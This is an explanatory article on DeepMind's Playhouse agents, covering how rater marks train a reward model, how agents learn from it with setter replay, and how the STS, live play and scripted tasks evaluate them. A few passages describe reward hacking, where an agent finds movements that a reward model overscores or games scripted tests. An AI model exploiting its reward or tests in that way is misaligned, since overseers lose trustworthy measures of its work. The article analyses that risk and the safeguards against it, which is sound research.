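The penalty for unmarked stretches, weighted by the constant C, limits how much utility changes between marks. Suppose a rater makes a single positive mark ten seconds into a recording. The comparisons across that mark only require utility to be higher afterwards, so a slow rise over the whole recording would satisfy them, but the agent would then earn reward while nothing useful was happening. The penalty discourages this by pulling together all the utilities before the mark, and likewise all those after it. The solution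 with the lowest loss is therefore close to a step, with nearly all of the change at the mark.

This treats the lack of a judgement from a rater as evidence that nothing changed, which is reasonable when the agent is standing still but less so when it is walking steadily towards the right shelf.

Pairs of moments with both kinds of marks between them are skipped. With 14 marks in five minutes, two moments several minutes apart will often have at least one mark of each kind between them, so most of the comparisons that train the network are between moments fairly close together. This creates difficulty for long tasks, a known weakness of the method.

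### A worked example

One of the paper's examples is an episode in which a person asks the agent to put a tissue roll in the bath. Raters gave positive marks for steps such as picking up an object and negative marks for setbacks such as dropping it on the floor. Suppose that the agent picks up the roll, which earns a positive mark, and then drops it, which earns a negative one. Suppose also that the partly trained network gives a utility of 0 at the start, 1.0 with the roll in the agent's hand and 0.4 with the roll on the floor. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

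| Pair of moments | Marks between them | Loss | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then roll in hand | Positive | −ln σ(1.0 − 0) ≈ 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Roll in hand, then roll on floor | Negative | −ln σ(1.0 − 0.4) ≈ 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Start, then roll on floor | Both | Skipped | +0.4 |

The network predicts the right direction of change in both of the pairs that count. It assigns a 73% probability to the pick-up being a change for the better, but only 65% to the drop being a change for the worse. The loss for the drop is therefore larger, and the next update will widen the utility gap more for the drop than for the pick-up. If the network had wrongly assigned the roll on the floor a utility of 1.5, the loss for the drop would have been about 0.97.

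The program skips the third pair because the marks don't show whether the agent is better off than when it started. The roll might now be beside the bath or under a cupboard.

The reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

where xₜ stands for everything seen and read up to time t. If each row of the example is a single step, the agent earns +1.0 for picking up the roll and −0.6 for dropping it. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use these numbers directly, without any rater present.

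The marks have no size, so the size of a reward comes mainly from the share of marks that are positive. Suppose 73% of raters' marks on a certain kind of event are positive. Leaving aside the penalty for unmarked stretches, the loss is lowest when the event raises utility by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. If 95% of the marks are positive, the best value is about 2.9. The penalty lowers these values, especially for events that raters often leave unmarked.

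The size of a reward reflects how consistently people mark an event, not how much the event matters. If raters mark entering the right room as reliably as they mark finishing the task, the two could earn similar rewards. This follows from the loss, but DeepMind didn't report measuring it.

Utility behaves more like a running score than a measure of how close the agent is to finishing its current task. The loss doesn't reset it to zero when a setter moves on to a new instruction, so utility should keep rising as an agent completes four instructions in a row.

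### Do comparisons within an episode work better?

DeepMind didn't train a second reward model on comparisons between whole episodes, so its study leaves this question open. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with simulated robot arms. They started with a reward model trained on successful runs, with elapsed time as the measure of progress. They then continued its training in different ways and used each version to help train robots on four tasks.

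The robots' success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 19.6% with the original kind of supervision alone and 19.4% when the researchers added preferences between whole runs. It rose to 36.7% when they instead added comparisons within a run, such as marking a dropped cup as a step back from a held one. This supports DeepMind's choice of within-run comparisons, but the experiment covered only four tasks, and the robots had one fixed task at a time, whereas Playhouse agents had to handle whatever a person typed.

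The same experiments also showed a danger in training with comparisons alone. When Nie and colleagues continued the training this way, the reward model learned which moments were better but not by how much. It got the direction of change right more often than any other version, but its outputs varied by only 0.002 on average within a run, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was far too little to guide a robot.

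IBT also relies on comparisons and has no measure of elapsed time to fix the scale. It may avoid this collapse because its loss keeps falling as the gap between two moments' scores widens, so training always favours separating them further. The reward also varied enough to improve the Playhouse agents, so the problem can't have been severe there.

### Making the most of the marks

The team built the reward model from the same parts as the agent, plus a small network that outputs the utility. It started with the parameters of a trained BC agent, so it had already learned a good deal about ducks, shelves and the words for them before it trained on any marks.

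While learning from the marks, the reward model also kept training on the BC agent's two original tasks, behavioural cloning and matching images to text. Their losses had the same weight as the IBT loss, and the team found that both tasks helped. This is probably because 14 clicks in five minutes give a large network little to learn from, whereas predicting actions gives it a target at every step.

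For each episode, the training program also had a 0.33 probability of creating an artificial negative example, in one of two ways. It could replace the setter's instruction with one from another episode, so that an agent that had correctly fetched a mug appeared to be ignoring a request to count chairs. Or it could replace what the solver said with something a solver had said elsewhere, which usually made a sensible answer wrong or irrelevant.

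Without examples that pair a video with the wrong instruction, the network might learn a shortcut. In most recordings, a solver that picks something up is doing what the setter asked, so a network could do quite well by treating every pick-up as progress, whatever the instruction. Swapping the instruction makes this shortcut fail, because the video stays the same but the judgement should change. A similar exercise had helped the 2020 evaluation model. Two setters may happen to ask for the same thing, so a swapped instruction can still match the video, but the team says this almost never happened.

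### The alternative of predicting the marks directly

IBT turns marks into comparisons, comparisons into utilities and utilities into rewards. The team also tried a more direct method, replacing the utility output with a classifier that predicted, at each time step, whether a rater would make a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark. The model was autoregressive, meaning each prediction also depended on the marks before it. To produce a reward, the program sampled a mark from the predicted probabilities and gave the agent 1, −1 or 0, respectively.

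The team kept the rest of the network, the extra exercises and the artificial negatives the same. Agents trained on this reward, which used human marks without IBT, did better than the BC agent but significantly worse than agents trained on the IBT reward, both on the scripted Position task and when people judged their recordings.

The paper doesn't establish why, but some reasons seem likely. A network that takes in 3.75 frames a second, as MIA did, processes 1,125 steps in five minutes, and only about 14 of them carry a mark. It could be right almost 99% of the time by always predicting no mark. It also has to predict exactly when a rater will click, and one rater may click as the agent's hand closes on the duck while another waits until the duck is in the air. IBT is less sensitive to timing, because a click half a second late affects only the pairs with a moment inside that half-second.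 Finally, drawing the reward at random adds noise, so the same good action might earn 1 one time and 0 the next.

### Checks on recordings it had not trained on

The team then compared the reward model's output with human marks on episodes it had held back from training. In one episode, a person asked the agent to make a row of yellow fruit. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and again when it placed the fruit on the floor, and raters had marked both moments as positive. The reward fell when the agent grabbed a red fruit by mistake, which raters had marked as negative.

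The team also tested the reward model on speech. They took an episode in which the agent had answered a question correctly, replaced the answer with various wrong ones, and ran the model again. The correct answer had earned a positive reward, and the wrong ones earned negative rewards. Plausible wrong answers received a smaller penalty than nonsensical ones, although the raters had only marked answers as good or bad.

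These are individual examples, and the team describes the match with human marks as qualitative. There is no figure comparable to the 2020 evaluation model's balanced accuracy, so it's hard to say how much more reliable the new model was on individual episodes. The GAIL discriminator had also passed a test of this kind in 2020, but its reward could never go below zero, so it couldn't penalise an agent for picking up the wrong thing, as the IBT reward could with the red fruit.

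## How were agents trained on each kind of reward?

To improve an agent with the reward model, DeepMind had to let it practise responding to a steady supply of requests. The team used recordings of people to provide them, although a live person would have been the most realistic partner.

### Why people did not give the requests live

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind explains that live training is difficult because most reinforcement learning algorithms are unstable and need a lot of experience. In the published settings, each update to the agent's parameters used 96 stretches of practice of 50 steps each. The paper doesn't state how long a step lasts, but at MIA's rate of 3.75 steps a second, one update uses about 21 minutes of play.

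A run of 100,000 updates (a round number for illustration) would therefore use about four years of play, more than all the Playhouse recordings of people playing together. DeepMind could have divided this play among many contractors, but every failed run or changed setting would have required about four more years of it.

For its main agent, the team chose setter replay, which it had first used in 2020. It also considered collecting a vast number of episodes between people and agents and learning from those alone. On a small scale, it tried training a network to play the setter.

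### One round of practice

Suppose that in one recording a person asks for an orange duck to go on a shelf. A round of practice then works like this:

1. The simulator restores the house as it was at the start of the recording, with the same rooms and the same objects in the same places.
2. It replays the human setter's movements and typing step by step. The agent takes the place of the original solver.
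3. The agent, which started with the BC agent's parameters, takes in the image and the chat and picks its next actions at random according to the probabilities its policy gives them.
4. The reward model takes in the same images and text and outputs a new utility. The change since the previous step is the agent's reward.
5. After 50 steps, the computer running the episode sends the whole stretch to a central computer, the learner, which updates the agent's parameters.

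The team had finished training the reward model before this began, so the reward didn't shift during practice as the GAIL reward had.

To use the rewards, the learner needs to know whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. The team therefore gave the agent a value head, a small extra network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.3 just before the agent grasps the duck. The grasp raises utility by 0.8, and the value head then predicts another 0.2. In the simplest version of the calculation, the result was better than expected by

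A = 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 − 0.3 ≈ 0.69

where 0.96 is a discount on later rewards. Researchers call A the advantage, and the loss for the step is

loss = −A × ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

This is the cloning loss with two changes. The action aₜ is now the agent's own, and A determines how much training raises the probability of that action, or lowers it when A is negative.

Many computers run episodes at once, each with its own copy of the policy. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) explains that these copies fall behind the learner between updates, so the learner receives actions that a slightly older policy chose. DeepMind corrected for this with V-trace, a method from *IMPALA* (2018). V-trace weights each step by how likely the current policy is to take the action, compared with the old policy. If the old policy gave the action a 40% chance and the current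 one gives it 20%, the step gets a weight of one half. In the *IMPALA* experiments, which capped the weight at one, V-trace did best on three of five test tasks, and training without any correction generally did worst.

### What a replayed setter cannot do

The recorded setter moves, types and waits as before, whatever the agent does. If a request to put the ball in the box could mean either of two balls, a sensible agent would ask which one, and the reward model may well reward the question, as raters did. But the agent gets no answer, because the person in the recording never saw the question, so it can learn to ask but not how to use the answer. And if the original solver asked which ball, the setter's reply appears at its recorded time even if the agent said nothing.

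Timing is another likely problem, because Playhouse episodes usually contain several requests. The human setter decided when to type each new request by watching the original solver, and the replay repeats that request at the same point in the episode. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that each instruction took 39 seconds on average in recordings of people, but a quarter took 18 seconds or less. An agent that needs 30 seconds for a task that took a person 18 would get the next request before finishing.

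The setter can also disturb objects that the agent needs, though this happened in only a very small fraction of episodes when the team used replay to test agents for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The team also left out requests to hand something over, since these need the setter to cooperate. For the Standardised Test Suite, the team made the setter stand still once the agent took control because, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the recorded actions were unlikely to make sense after the agent had done something different.

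Finally, replay limits practice to requests that people have already made, in the houses where they made them. The agent doesn't seem to have memorised these, since it earned about as much modelled reward per episode on recordings held back from training as on those it practised with.

### What the reward adds up to

Because each step's reward is the change in utility, the utilities between the first and last steps cancel out in the sum over an episode of T steps:

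(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

where Uₜ is short for U(xₜ). The plain total therefore depends only on the utility at the start and at the end. An agent that picks up a duck for +1 and drops it for −1 is back at zero, so it can't build up reward by doing this over and over. It could if the team had simply paid it for each pick-up. (The cancelling is exact, but the reward model takes the whole history into account, so utility may not return to quite the same value after a drop.)

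DeepMind trained the agent on a discounted total of rewards rather than the plain total. The discount factor was 0.96, so each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.96. The calculations below follow from the reward formula and this discount factor, but DeepMind doesn't give them.

Suppose utility starts at 0, rises to 1 when the agent reaches step k, and stays there. The only reward that isn't zero comes from the last move into step k, after k − 1 steps of delay, so at the start it is worth 0.96^(k−1):

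| Utility reaches 1 at | Time at 3.75 steps a second | Worth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 3 seconds | 0.69 |
| Step 25 | 7 seconds | 0.38 |
| Step 50 | 13 seconds | 0.14 |
| Step 146 | 39 seconds | 0.003 |

The agent ends up with the same utility in every row, but it gains far more by getting there quickly. The general formula shows why:

discounted total = 0.96^(T−1) × U_T − U₀ + 0.04 × (U₁ + 0.96 U₂ + 0.96² U₃ + … + 0.96^(T−2) U_{T−1})

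In a long episode the first term is close to zero, and the agent can't change U₀. The rest is in effect a reward of 4% of the current utility at every step, with early steps counting most, so the agent does best by raising utility soon and keeping it high. Picking up a duck at step 10 and dropping it at step 20 is now worth about 0.23 instead of zero, but holding on to it is worth three times as much.

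The last row of the table shows the time an average instruction took in the recordings. At the moment of the request, the reward for finishing a task that long is worth almost nothing, so the agent must learn its early actions mainly from rewards for progress along the way, such as finding the duck and picking it up. This makes the raters' marks for partial progress very important.

The discount also makes the agent favor earlier gains. Suppose it has to lower utility by 0.5 immediately, perhaps by clearing a shelf, to raise it by 1.5 later. The plan is worth about +0.19 if the gain comes at step 20, but about −0.30 if it comes at step 50, in which case the agent would do better to leave the shelf alone.

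Even so, this agent looked much further ahead than the 2020 agents, which had a discount factor of 0.9 and acted 15 times a second. At those settings, a reward's value halved with every 0.4 seconds of delay. With the 2022 settings, it takes about 4.5 seconds to halve.

### The rest of the training objective

Reinforcement learning was only part of the training. Each update combined the 96 stretches of practice with 96 stretches of recorded human play, with different losses for each half. The table lists the weight of each loss. DeepMind gives few reasons for its choices, so the last column is partly interpretation.

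| Loss | Weight | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of movement | 1 | Losing human-like skills while chasing reward |
| Cloning of speech | 5 | The same for speech, which is rare in the recordings |
| Matching images to text | 1 | Forgetting which words go with which objects |
| Reinforcement of movement | 0.5 | Copying people's mistakes and failing to recover from its own |
| Reinforcement of speech | 0.1 | Giving answers that are typical of people but wrong |
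| Value prediction | 1 | Noisy updates, by providing an expected reward to compare with |
| Speech-timing penalty | 0.001 | Speaking much more or less often than the BC agent |

The weights don't show directly how much each part mattered, because the losses differ in size. A weight of 5 on a loss that is usually tiny may have less effect than a weight of 0.5 on a large one.

The cloning losses were probably the most important safeguard against errors in the reward model. Raters had marked only the behaviour of people and imitation agents, and DeepMind acknowledges that a reward model's scores are useful only for behaviour close to what people have judged. An agent trained on reward alone might find some odd movement that the reward model happened to score highly. Cloning makes this less likely by pushing the agent's behaviour towards what people do.

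The extra weight on speech makes sense because solvers seldom talk. In the 2020 recordings, only about one step in 2,000 contained speech for the agent to learn, and plain cloning produced very poor speech no matter how long the team trained the agent. At that time, the team gave speech a weight of 50.

The last row of the table concerns a separate part of the policy that decides at every step whether to speak. The team penalised this part for moving away from the BC agent's probabilities, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Developers of language models usually apply such a penalty to everything the model writes. DeepMind found that only this decision needed it, presumably because cloning already kept the rest of the policy from changing too much.

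The paper doesn't explain why the timing of speech was a problem, but two reasons seem likely. Movement and speech shared the same reward, so an agent that happened to say "yes" while lifting the right duck would get credit for both. The agent also decides at each step whether to speak, so small changes in the probability of speaking have large effects. Over the 1,125 steps of a five-minute episode, an agent with a 0.1% chance of speaking at each step speaks about once, and one with a 1% chance speaks about 11 times.

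### What is known about the scripted-reward agent

DeepMind reports much less about the comparison agent, whose results appear in two charts under the label "BC+RL (scripted reward)". The team briefly explains that it trained this agent by reinforcement learning on the six probe tasks, with the program's score as the reward. Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that these tasks were for evaluation only and that agents never received rewards from the environment, which can only be true of the other agents.

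If the tasks worked as they had in 2020, the program set up each practice episode, gave the agent a request and scored the result. This required no recordings, raters or reward model, so the team could generate as many episodes as it wanted.

The requests would have varied very little. The Playroom had 23 kinds of small object and 10 kinds of furniture, so the six templates can make only about 900 different sentences. The Playhouse had more kinds of object, but even 100 kinds would give about 10,000 sentences, just over 1% of the number that people typed there.

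| | Human-feedback agent | Scripted-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Change in the reward model's utility | The program's score for the task |
| When reward can come | At any step, for progress or mistakes | Once, on success (2020 rules) |
| Instructions | Whatever human setters had typed | Six templates with object names filled in |
| Situations | Houses from recorded episodes, with a setter moving about and often several requests in a row | Houses set up by the program, with one request per episode (2020 rules) |
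| Starting point | The BC agent | Not stated, but the label suggests the BC agent |
| Other losses | Cloning, matching and the speech-timing penalty | Not stated, but the label suggests at least cloning |

The two agents therefore differed in what they practised as well as in the reward they received.

The paper also does not report how long the scripted-reward agent trained, how many runs the team tried, whether the team trained one agent on all six tasks or a separate agent for each, or whether it adjusted any settings to suit the new reward. The discount factor might have needed adjusting. At 0.96, a score of one that arrives 30 seconds after the request is worth about 0.01 at the time of the request, and the 2020 rules gave nothing for progress in between. The agent did well on its six tasks, so its settings were evidently good enough for them.

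The weight on the cloning loss is a more important omission. If the team kept that loss at full strength, the agent was still learning from recordings of people responding to many kinds of requests, which makes its trouble with people more surprising. If the team reduced or dropped the loss, the agent could have forgotten much of what it knew.

### Replacing the recordings with a learned setter

DeepMind also ran a trial that kept the human-feedback approach but changed the source of the requests. It trained a network with the same design as the solver to imitate human setters, then froze that network and used it to give requests during practice. Unlike a recording, a learned setter can respond to the agent and make new requests in new houses.

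The difficulty is that its requests have to make sense, be possible in the house at hand, and vary enough to be useful practice. Setters trained in 2020 had struggled with this. When people mentioned a coloured object, it was in the room 87% of the time. The figure was 69% for the best agents and 24% for an agent trained by cloning alone. (People scored below 100% partly because they used colour words that the checking program didn't recognise.)

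Solvers that practised with the learned setter did as well in live evaluation as those that practised with replay, but significantly worse on the Standardised Test Suite. The team suspected that the hardest scenarios caused the gap, so it tested both kinds of solver on an older set of scenarios with easier instructions. They scored about the same on that set.

This fits the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of scenarios differ in more than difficulty. The older ones came from people playing with other people, while the harder ones came from people playing with agents. If the explanation is right, this may be because imitating setters mostly produces typical requests, which would give the solver little practice with unusual ones. The learned setter's ability to reply didn't bring a visible benefit in live evaluation either, though DeepMind didn't separately test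 the quality of its replies.

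## How can agents be tested when no program can score them?

People can judge agents directly, but this is slow and expensive. DeepMind therefore used cheaper measures as well, and checked whether they ranked agents in the same order as people did. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the four measures the team had by May 2022:

| Measure | Who or what judges | Cost |
|---|---|---|
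| Action prediction | A computer, which checks the agent's predictions against recorded human actions | Almost nothing once the recordings exist |
| Scripted probe tasks | A hand-written program | Programmers' time to write and repair the scripts, then very little |
| Live evaluation | The person giving the instructions | About 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or some 180 hours of play |
| Standardised Test Suite (STS) | Raters watching recordings | Less than a sixth of the human hours of live evaluation, plus the one-off work of choosing scenarios |

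### Predicting what people did

To measure action prediction, the team calculates the cloning loss on recordings that the agent did not train on. This check can run automatically throughout training and helps catch technical faults. But the loss is an average over all actions, so it gives little weight to the few that decide whether a task succeeds.

The paper's example is a T-shaped maze, where the only choice that matters is which way to turn at the end of the corridor. Suppose the corridor takes 99 steps (the numbers here are invented). One agent gives each of the person's steps a probability of 0.95 but the correct turn only 0.1, for a loss of about 7.4. Another gives every action 0.9, including the turn, for a loss of about 10.5. The first agent scores better because its loss is lower, even though it turns the wrong way nine times out of ten.

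Something similar happened in the Playhouse. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* tested stopping training when the loss on held-out recordings was lowest, a standard precaution against overfitting. In every case, people rated the resulting agent lower than one that had trained for longer.

### Live evaluation

In live evaluation, a person plays the setter for five minutes with the agent as the solver. The person types a request, watches what the agent does and marks the result as a success or failure before typing the next request. In the May 2022 study, people gave about 3.5 instructions per episode, so 2,200 episodes produced around 7,700 judgments on each agent.

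In the 2020 version, setters gave one request per episode, and other people judged the recordings afterwards. The team collected 27,895 judged episodes across four agents. Since 2021, setters have judged the episodes themselves. Each setter is the one person who knows what the request meant, but has also just spent several minutes with the agent and may have grown patient or irritated.

DeepMind treats live evaluation as the gold standard because it comes closest to what the agents are for. But the results are noisy, mainly because people choose their own requests and apply their own standards, and both vary from person to person and from one session to the next. With 7,700 independent verdicts and a success rate of 70%, chance alone would typically move the result by only about half a percentage point.

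People also adapted to weaker agents by giving them somewhat easier instructions, which suggests that live evaluation understates the differences between agents. For example, a strong agent might succeed at 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 80% and 40%. If half of the requests are hard for both, they score 75% and 60%. If people make only a fifth of the weak agent's requests hard, its score rises to 72%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The paper doesn't report how large the real shift was, so we can't correct for it.

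In 2021, setters gave agents the same kinds of requests they gave other people. They weren't trying to make the agents fail, so the success rates measure how well agents do with cooperative users.

Finally, an agent must be fast enough to play in real time. Many of the team's agents ran at closer to half that speed, and the largest agent, with 165 million parameters, was too slow for live evaluation.

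### One STS scenario from start to score

The STS keeps the human requests and human judges but removes the live conversation. The paper's example starts with a recording in which one person asked another to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The test then works like this:

1. The simulator restores the house as it was in the recording.
2. A program replays what happened up to the request. The agent receives the images and text that the human solver received, and the program makes it repeat the solver's actions. Its memory therefore contains the same history as if it had played that part itself.
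3. At the takeover point, here just after the request, the agent starts to choose its own actions. It has a fixed amount of time.
4. The computer saves the result as a new recording and repeats the process until there are ten. These continuations differ mainly because the agent picks its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities.
5. Raters watch the recordings and place one mark on each, at the first moment of success or of failure.
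6. The agent's score is the percentage of continuations marked as successes.

In one successful continuation, the agent picked up the pillow and touched the right candle with it. In a failed one, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion. It had evidently recognized "touch" and "yellow candle" but not how the rest of the sentence fitted together.

Raters are supposed to mark a failure if the agent fails before it succeeds. An agent that picks up the wrong candle, puts it back and then does the task correctly might therefore be marked as failing, if the rater counts picking up the wrong candle as a failure. A live setter would probably overlook the mistake.

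The first suite had 16 categories of request with ten scenarios each, and every agent produced 1,600 recordings, ten per scenario. The team chose the scenarios from a month of prompted play between people, kept them out of the training data, and included easy and hard ones in each category. Every agent faces the same situations, so people can't give a weaker agent easier requests.

Raters work faster than live setters because they can skip through a video and don't have to think of a request. Using the STS, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer people, and had tested more than 500 agents by the time of the paper.

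The categories also show where an agent is weak, such as arranging objects, which most agents did badly. An agent without vision failed almost completely at instructions but did reasonably well on questions, presumably by guessing common answers. The overall score doesn't correct for guessing, so guessing may account for part of any agent's result on questions.

The raters are still a running cost, and the team hoped to replace them with a model. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) trained models on STS recordings to judge success, then tested them on agents and tasks they hadn't seen. But *SIMA 2* still used human raters for tasks where it was hard to write a program to check success.

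### What a motionless setter rules out

Because the setter stands still and says nothing after the takeover point, the STS can't test anything that needs the setter's help.

The method's main limitation is that it doesn't allow two-way dialogue. As in setter replay, nobody answers the agent's questions, so an agent that has learned to ask sensible ones may score worse than one that always guesses. The team suggested splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing only the agent's next remark. But the program would return the agent to the human solver's path before each remark, so the test wouldn't show whether the agent could keep its own conversation on track.

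The agent can't hand over an object either, because the setter can't take it. But at least seven of the requests printed in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ask for this, such as "Hand me a cushion from bedroom which is right of bed". If the setter also stood still in that suite, the agent could at most bring the cushion and hold it out, and raters had to decide whether that was enough.

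### Which measure agrees best with live evaluation?

The team compared the measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the agents. To calculate it, rank the agents by each of the two measures and take the difference d between each agent's two ranks. If there are n agents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations with live evaluation were 0.46 for action prediction, 0.64 for scripted probe tasks and 0.81 for the STS.

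This is good evidence that the STS tracks live evaluation, but weaker evidence that it tracks it much better than the scripted tasks do. Judging from the published p-values, the comparison covered only about 20 agents. With that few agents, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92 for the STS and from 0.25 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. Because both measures were tested on the same agents, the comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but the gap could still be much smaller or larger than 0.17.

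The STS also had an advantage in matching live evaluation, because the team based its categories largely on the prompts used there. The paper notes that researchers can choose scenarios to raise the correlation. This is reasonable if the aim is a substitute that takes fewer resources than live evaluation, but the higher correlation may not hold for new agents.

### Why scripted scores looked better in 2020

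In 2020, the team was more confident in its cheap measures. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that its evaluations, from scripted tests to live play, "generally agree with one another" about which agents are better. (It made an exception for action prediction, which had already proved unreliable.) Its results support this. The table compares each agent's average on the six scripted tasks, calculated from the published scores, with its success rate according to raters who watched recordings:

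| Agent | Average scripted score | Success rate from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning without vision | 20% | 2% |
| Cloning | 28% | 20% |
| Cloning with auxiliary tasks | 45% | 37% |
| The same with GAIL | 52% | 47% |
| The same with GAIL and setter replay | 57% | 57% |

The agents are in the same order in both columns. But even a crude test could rank these agents, since one was blind and the raters' figures for the others were about ten points or more apart.

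By 2022, the team was comparing many agents that were all fairly good, and it found that scripted scores became a poor guide above a certain level of competence. A single correlation can hide this. Suppose there are ten agents, and the scripts rank the five worst correctly but put the five best in exactly the reverse order. The squared differences add up to 40, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 40 / 990 ≈ 0.76

This is higher than the 0.64 DeepMind measured, but anyone who used these scripts to choose among the five best agents would pick the worst of them.

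The link weakens for two likely reasons. An agent that can't find or grasp a duck fails both the scripted tests and the tests with people. Once agents can do this, they differ more in how they handle unusual wording, arrangements of objects and conversation, which the scripts don't cover. The differences between good agents are also smaller, so an error in a script is more likely to change their ranking. Action prediction has a similar problem, because many of the better agents scored close to the best achievable value.

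The view changed gradually. The 2020 paper already predicted that scripted tests would drift away from human judgement as tasks became more complex. The 2021 paper says that better agents generally had better scores, but that human judges did not always see an improvement when the score rose. The 2022 evaluation paper adds the correlations and a warning that scripts can be gamed. Its example is an agent designed only to do one manipulation task well. If the agent couldn't speak, it would be of little use to a person, however high its score on that task.

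### Why people scored only 73%

An agent's score means little without a human score to compare it with. On the first STS suite, the average annotator scored roughly 73%, while experts could get close to 100%. The tasks were therefore possible, and most of the average annotator's failures must have been avoidable.

The team's review of 100 human attempts marked as failures helps to explain the gap. If the sample is representative, we can divide the missing 27 points in the same proportions:

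| Reason for the failure | Share of reviewed failures | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25% | 7 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19% | 5 |
| Player ran out of time | 13% | 4 |
| Player had trouble with the controls | 2% | 1 |
| Rater was very strict | 15% | 4 |
| Case was ambiguous | 15% | 4 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11% | 3 |

About 16 points come from the players and 11 from the judging (the rounded figures in the table add up to slightly more). Some players stacked objects so badly that the objects fell off. Some scenarios had such tight deadlines that players who didn't start immediately were likely to run out of time. Strict raters sometimes failed players for typing an unnecessary message, even when they had done the task.

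An agent that matches the average annotator on this suite has therefore matched people who were sometimes careless or unfairly marked. The best agents had reached about that level by May 2022 but were still well behind the experts.

People seem to have done much better in live evaluation than on the STS, so "human level" means a different success rate on each test. MIA's live success rate of just over 70% was 75% of the human rate, which puts the human rate at around 94%. Part of the difference may be that a live setter can choose a reasonable request and wait for the solver to finish, while the STS has fixed deadlines and the team deliberately included hard scenarios.

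Rating errors also affect the agents' scores. To monitor raters, the team slipped in reference recordings whose correct labels it knew, and the raters' balanced accuracy on these was close to 90%. If raters misjudge a tenth of successes and a tenth of failures, an agent that really succeeds a fraction p of the time will score

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then score 82%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would score 66%. The errors shrink the gap from 20 points to 16 but don't change which agent ranks higher. This assumes raters are equally accurate with every agent, which may not be true if one agent produces more borderline cases.

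### Which agents the correlation covers

The 0.81 comes entirely from variants of MIA. Some had trained on a quarter or a sixteenth of the data, some had larger or smaller networks, one had no vision, and others had changes to how they processed language or chose movements. All had learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning on scripted or any other rewards.

The later study nevertheless relied on the STS to show how well the scripted-reward agent handled human requests. It is an assumption that the STS also predicts live results for such an agent, though a fairly safe one in some respects. People wrote the requests and judged the results, so the agent couldn't do well just by satisfying a program's rule. But the STS starts each test from a history that a human solver created. An agent trained on short scripted episodes might do better or worse after five minutes of its own behaviour,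 with a setter who reacts to it.

The 0.81 is for the older suite, but the later study also used a new, harder one. The choice of suite can affect the result. When the team compared practice using a learned setter with practice using setter replay, results on the older suite matched live evaluation, but results on the newer suite did not.

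## How did the two kinds of agent score?

The human-feedback agent's average reward per episode rose steadily from the BC agent's level during training. This shows only that the agent improved by the reward model's standard. If the reward model had scored some odd movement too highly, the reward could have risen while people saw no improvement. DeepMind therefore used three tests that didn't involve the reward model: the six scripted tasks, a new and harder STS, and live evaluation.

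*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents most of its results as charts. The only overall success rate in the text is 89%, for the human-feedback agent in live evaluation. The table shows which tests each agent has results for and how the paper describes those results.

| Agent | Six scripted tasks | STS (162 hard scenarios) | Live evaluation |
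|---|---|---|---|
| BC agent (71 million parameters) | Worse than the human-feedback agent on all six | Significantly worse than the human-feedback agent | Significantly worse than the human-feedback agent |
| Larger BC agent (165 million parameters) | Worse than the human-feedback agent | Worse than the human-feedback agent | No published score |
| Human-feedback agent (71 million parameters) | Better than both BC agents | Better than both BC agents | 89%, which is 92% or 93% of the human rate |
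| Scripted-reward agent | Did well | Scored poorly | No published score |

### The six scripted tasks

The team gives the most detail about Position, a task where the program asks the agent to put one object next to another. During imitation training, the agent's success rate rose and then levelled off after about 700,000 updates. From that point, an agent that continued with imitation alone did not improve, while one that also trained to earn the human-feedback reward succeeded about twice as often.

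Longer training therefore can't explain the gain. The BC agent also doesn't seem to have been short of examples. If its updates were the same size as those in the later training, and it took 3.75 steps a second like MIA, its 700,000 updates would cover about 28 years of play. The Playhouse recordings set aside for training in 2021 total about 2.6 years, so the agent would have gone through them roughly eleven times.

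"Twice" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 40% to 80%. The BC agent can't have scored much above 50%, because twice its score would then exceed 100%.

The human-feedback agent made this gain without receiving the program's score as a reward, though it had practised similar requests in people's own words. The team's prompts for people instructing agents included one close to each of the six tasks, such as asking the other player to count something or to position one thing relative to another. The scripted tasks therefore tested whether skills learned from people's varied requests carried over to short, uniform ones, and on all six tasks they did.

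This also makes the agent's scores fairly good evidence of skill, because it had no chance to learn the quirks of the scripts. Under the 2020 rule for Position, an agent could pass by carrying a duck past a bed, but the human-feedback agent earned nothing extra for satisfying that rule. It could still have passed by accident, perhaps more often than the BC agent if it moved more objects. Accidents probably don't explain a doubling, especially since people also judged the agent better in the other two tests.

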